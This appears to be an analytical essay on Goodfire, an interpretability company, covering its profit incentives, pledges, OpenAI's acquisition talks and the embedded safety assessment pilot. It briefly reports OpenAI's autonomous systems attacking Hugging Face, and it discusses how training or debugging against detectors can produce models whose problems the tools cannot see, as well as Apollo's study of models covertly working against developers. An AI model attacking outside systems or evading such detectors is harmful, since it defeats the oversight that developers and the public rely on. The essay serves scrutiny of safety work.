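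The critic thanked McGrath for the pledge and said that his condition about frontier training had substantially changed their view, because they had assumed Goodfire planned to use these techniques on frontier models almost immediately. The critic also supported research into how much training on interpretability damages detectors, and agreed that a train/test split might help, but didn't think Goodfire was the right organisation to do that research, partly because of its commercial focus.

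Frontier labs could also adopt the technique without Goodfire. Nanda thought this unlikely in the near future, since changing a lab's training software is a lot of trouble and labs would do it only for a large gain. A commenter replied that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that this version would be easier than the others. Another commenter expected labs to use any method that seems to stop reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it breaks detectors. If so, McGrath's condition would restrain Goodfire more than it restrains frontier labs.

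Goodfire is now much closer to frontier training than it was when McGrath set the condition. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work Goodfire will do inside the company. According to that description, the work is mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to make their models safer.

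Monitoring a training run is very different from rewarding a model for a low probe score, and nothing in the description suggests that Goodfire's probes will be part of the reward. But debugging could create some of the same pressure. If OpenAI's researchers keep adjusting a run until Goodfire's tools find nothing wrong, they may fix the problems, or they may end up with a model whose problems the tools can't detect. A few manual adjustments put far less pressure on a detector than thousands of automatic training steps, but OpenAI would still need to do the final check with detectors that its researchers hadn't used to decide what to change.

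## Do customers and investors shape what it studies?

Apollo Research had also considered whether to be a business or a nonprofit, so its head, Marius Hobbhahn, replied in detail when Ho posted *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* in 2023. He thought that doing profitable safety work at a company was possible but would be hard, and he described two ways a well-intentioned founder could fail.

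In his first example, the founder builds a product solely to fund safety research. The company then needs more people on the product to survive, so its best staff move over to it. Investors, status and growth all encourage this shift, while the incentives to work on safety are much less tangible. In the second example, a company sets out to test the most advanced models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. It finds that only a few firms build them, while many others would pay well for tests of ordinary models, so it gradually moves to that work.

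Hobbhahn also feared that each step would be easy to justify. A founder can say that a profitable year will help the company grow and hire, and sometimes that's true. After a few such years, though, the company has some investors who have only ever cared about the product and some staff who only want to ship it, so turning back is hard. He advised founders to take money only from funders who fully believe in the mission.

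Ho agreed that the choice of business was critical and that culture and investors mattered a great deal. Besides matching revenue to the mission, he had recommended incorporating as a public benefit corporation "with the mission of building safe AI". He accepted that stronger safeguards might be preferable, but expected investors to avoid unusual governance because OpenAI's nonprofit board had fired Sam Altman the month before and taken him back within days. He also saw little benefit in such governance for a company that poses little catastrophic risk itself.

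Goodfire did become a public benefit corporation, but its stated purpose of advancing people's understanding of AI is broader than the one Ho had recommended. Finding signs of Alzheimer's in a DNA model fits that purpose as well as catching a deceptive chatbot does. The legal form allows Goodfire's directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to. In Delaware, where most venture-backed startups incorporate, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose.

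Another commenter summed up all of Hobbhahn's points as saying that people do better alignment work when they don't have to worry about profits. The commenter agreed, but said this helps only people with another source of money, and that donations were scarce. "Work a day job and work nights on alignment?" the commenter asked. Scarce funding is a good reason to start a company if the alternative is no research at all, but it doesn't answer Hobbhahn's worry about which research the company will end up doing. Nonprofits have to please their funders too, but donors who care about safety at least want their money spent on it.

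Hobbhahn's second example fits Goodfire fairly well, since Rakuten, Prima Mente and the Mayo Clinic are not building the models he was worried about. Goodfire can reply that its methods carry over from one network to another better than tests do. A test written for one company's shopping assistant is of little use elsewhere, whereas a researcher who has learned to train a good probe on a small model can try the same on a large one. But some of what Goodfire learns from clients, such as how the length of DNA fragments relates to Alzheimer's, has no obvious use in controlling advanced AI.

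### Which customers does it need?

Goodfire's prices suggest that interpretability researchers alone can't provide the money it needs. At the full price, each Silico user brings in $12,000 a year. Even 150 users, more people than Ho thought worked full time on interpretability in 2025, would bring in only $1.8 million a year, very little for a company valued at over $1 billion.

A large client project can bring in $1 million or more, while it takes 83 Silico users to bring in $1 million a year. To earn $100 million a year, Goodfire would need more than 8,000 users, about a hundred large projects, or a mix of the two. It therefore has to sell to many engineers at ordinary companies or to fewer organisations with large budgets. Drug developers, large technology firms and frontier labs could afford such projects, but most safety researchers could not.

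The host of The Cognitive Revolution credited Goodfire in 2026 with "a first wave of blue-chip customers". Frontier labs are the most awkward potential customers, because they build the models that safety researchers most want to examine and also have the most to gain from tools that make models more capable. Ho's 2023 post described the labs as a small market for services such as attacking models to find their weaknesses, but one where each customer might pay a lot.

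### McGrath's forecast

McGrath pledged that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. In February 2026, his critic on LessWrong responded by asking why the pledge didn't rule out selling to the leading labs, since they had openly said they hoped to build such a system within two or three years.

McGrath replied that frontier labs were "highly unlikely" to be among Goodfire's main customers because they would be terrible ones commercially. There are only a few of them, and each would want exclusive use of a technique, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worth making. That price would give a lab a strong incentive to do the work itself, since the technology is close to what labs are already good at. The best techniques would probably also need major changes to a lab's training software, and Goodfire could hardly help with those without revealing its methods.

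He still wouldn't promise to turn the labs away. Goodfire might want to sell them tools that monitor a model while it is in use, which he thought almost certainly harmless, or modest improvements such as fewer hallucinations. And if Goodfire found a way to train on interpretability that met his safety conditions, the technique would be "worthless unless actually deployed when it counts". He admitted he hadn't yet worked out how it would get deployed.

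The critic welcomed the answer but couldn't see how Goodfire's investors expected to make money, because all the money seemed to be in frontier training. The critic expected a lab to buy Goodfire after a period as a customer or partner. An acquisition would avoid most of the problems McGrath had listed with labs as customers, because the lab would have exclusive use of Goodfire's techniques, have no supplier to cut out and see all of its methods. Those problems therefore also give a lab reason to buy the company.

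They also disagreed about how much Goodfire's income depends on training models with interpretability. Another commenter thought this was one of several directions and not crucial to the company's profits, and McGrath confirmed it. The critic had heard the opposite from several people who had worked with Goodfire or knew people there. Goodfire advertises Silico to customers as a way to use a model's internals to decide what the model learns, which gives the critic some support. But customers can do that with small, specialised models, so Goodfire could earn money from it without selling anything to a frontier lab.

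As a further reason for distrust, the critic wrote that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company, and had sometimes asked them to keep the agreements secret. McGrath called the point fair and said that Goodfire's default paperwork no longer included such agreements, but he didn't think it appropriate to discuss details. He accepted that this would make the critic trust Goodfire less, and hoped that the company's future actions would make up for it.

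His answer suggests that the agreements used to be standard, but it doesn't make clear whether Goodfire has released the people who signed them or still uses such agreements in special cases. This matters because the drift Hobbhahn described happens gradually, through decisions that each look sensible. Employees would be the first to notice that safety projects kept losing staff to client work, and such an agreement could stop them from telling anyone after they left.

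### OpenAI's offer

Within months of that exchange, OpenAI and Goodfire discussed "a possible acquisition or partnership", according to The Information. The acquisition price under consideration was more than $5 billion, at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February.

The critic was right that a frontier lab would want to buy Goodfire, but has so far been wrong about the outcome. Mowshowitz, summarising The Information's report, writes that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. He tells readers to judge its motives for themselves. "More valuable" could mean that an independent Goodfire would do more good, as Ho has long argued, or that its shares would be worth more later.

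The refusal is weak evidence that investors do not simply push Goodfire towards the quickest profit. Those who bought in February could have roughly quadrupled their money in less than a year, but venture capitalists often prefer to wait for a larger return. Some investors may also have objected to OpenAI as the buyer. Anthropic, a Goodfire shareholder, is one of OpenAI's main rivals, and Menlo has invested in both Goodfire and Anthropic. This gives Menlo a possible motive for opposing a sale, but it is not evidence that Menlo did so.

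The argument that investors have influenced Goodfire's research is mostly about motives of this kind. In the February exchange, the critic didn't name any study that an investor had ordered or stopped. Customers' influence is easier to see, because Goodfire's work on personal data and medical models follows directly from what its clients do.

### Working inside OpenAI

The talks did not lead to a sale, but Goodfire will work inside OpenAI. In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced its pilot with Goodfire and the three other organisations.

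Many safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of the promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

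Goodfire's monitoring and debugging will mainly serve OpenAI's own staff. In the announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI describes the "primary audience" as "internal OpenAI researchers". The other three organisations are checking OpenAI's work. Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.

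Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he is glad OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired in October, made a similar complaint about the whole programme. He wrote on X that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

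It isn't clear that OpenAI is paying Goodfire. The passage about Goodfire doesn't mention money, and "contract work" is Mowshowitz's impression of the arrangement. Transluce, a nonprofit, by contrast states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will accept payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. McGrath's forecast about customers still stands if Goodfire is working on similar terms. But if OpenAI is paying, a frontier lab became a customer within ten months of his calling that highly unlikely, though perhaps not a main one.

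The public terms for publishing results also differ. Transluce controls what goes into its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential material. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but it can reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, including anything Transluce had to leave out of the public report.

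Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it considers essential (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

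Apollo soon had reason to use that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. Because Apollo disclosed the limits, readers of any inconclusive report will know that restricted access may be part of the reason.

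OpenAI's description of Goodfire's work is much vaguer. OpenAI says Goodfire will "publish learnings and findings as the collaboration progresses", but doesn't commit it to a final report or mention a right to explain what it couldn't examine. Goodfire's agreement may well include such a right, and NPR reports that assessors in general can publish once OpenAI has removed confidential information. But Goodfire could meet the stated commitment by publishing a new method for finding features and leaving out what the features revealed about OpenAI's models.

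Still, working with OpenAI lets Goodfire test whether its methods work on a closed frontier model, which it could not do with Rakuten or the Mayo Clinic. Hobbhahn worried that paying customers would draw a safety company away from the most dangerous models, but this arrangement brings Goodfire closer to those models. It also gives Goodfire an answer to McGrath's problem of how a good technique would reach the training runs where it matters. OpenAI's researchers can act on a finding immediately, whereas a public report might arrive after the company has trained and released the model.

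The same arrangement makes Goodfire dependent on OpenAI. Goodfire needs OpenAI's permission to keep studying its models, and it may later want more work there or a better takeover offer. Suppose Goodfire's researchers found that a detector for deception stopped working halfway through a training run. They would have every reason to tell OpenAI, which would want to fix the problem, but less reason to tell the public if OpenAI released the model anyway, since they could lose the access their research relied on if their report embarrassed the company.

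The critic's question about McGrath's pledge is also harder to answer now. If OpenAI is trying to build AI that improves itself, Goodfire could bring that goal closer by helping to debug OpenAI's training runs, even when the purpose is safety. Goodfire can reasonably say that someone should be looking inside those models while OpenAI trains them. For people outside OpenAI, though, Goodfire's work is a poor substitute for an independent audit, because its main readers will be the people whose models it examines.
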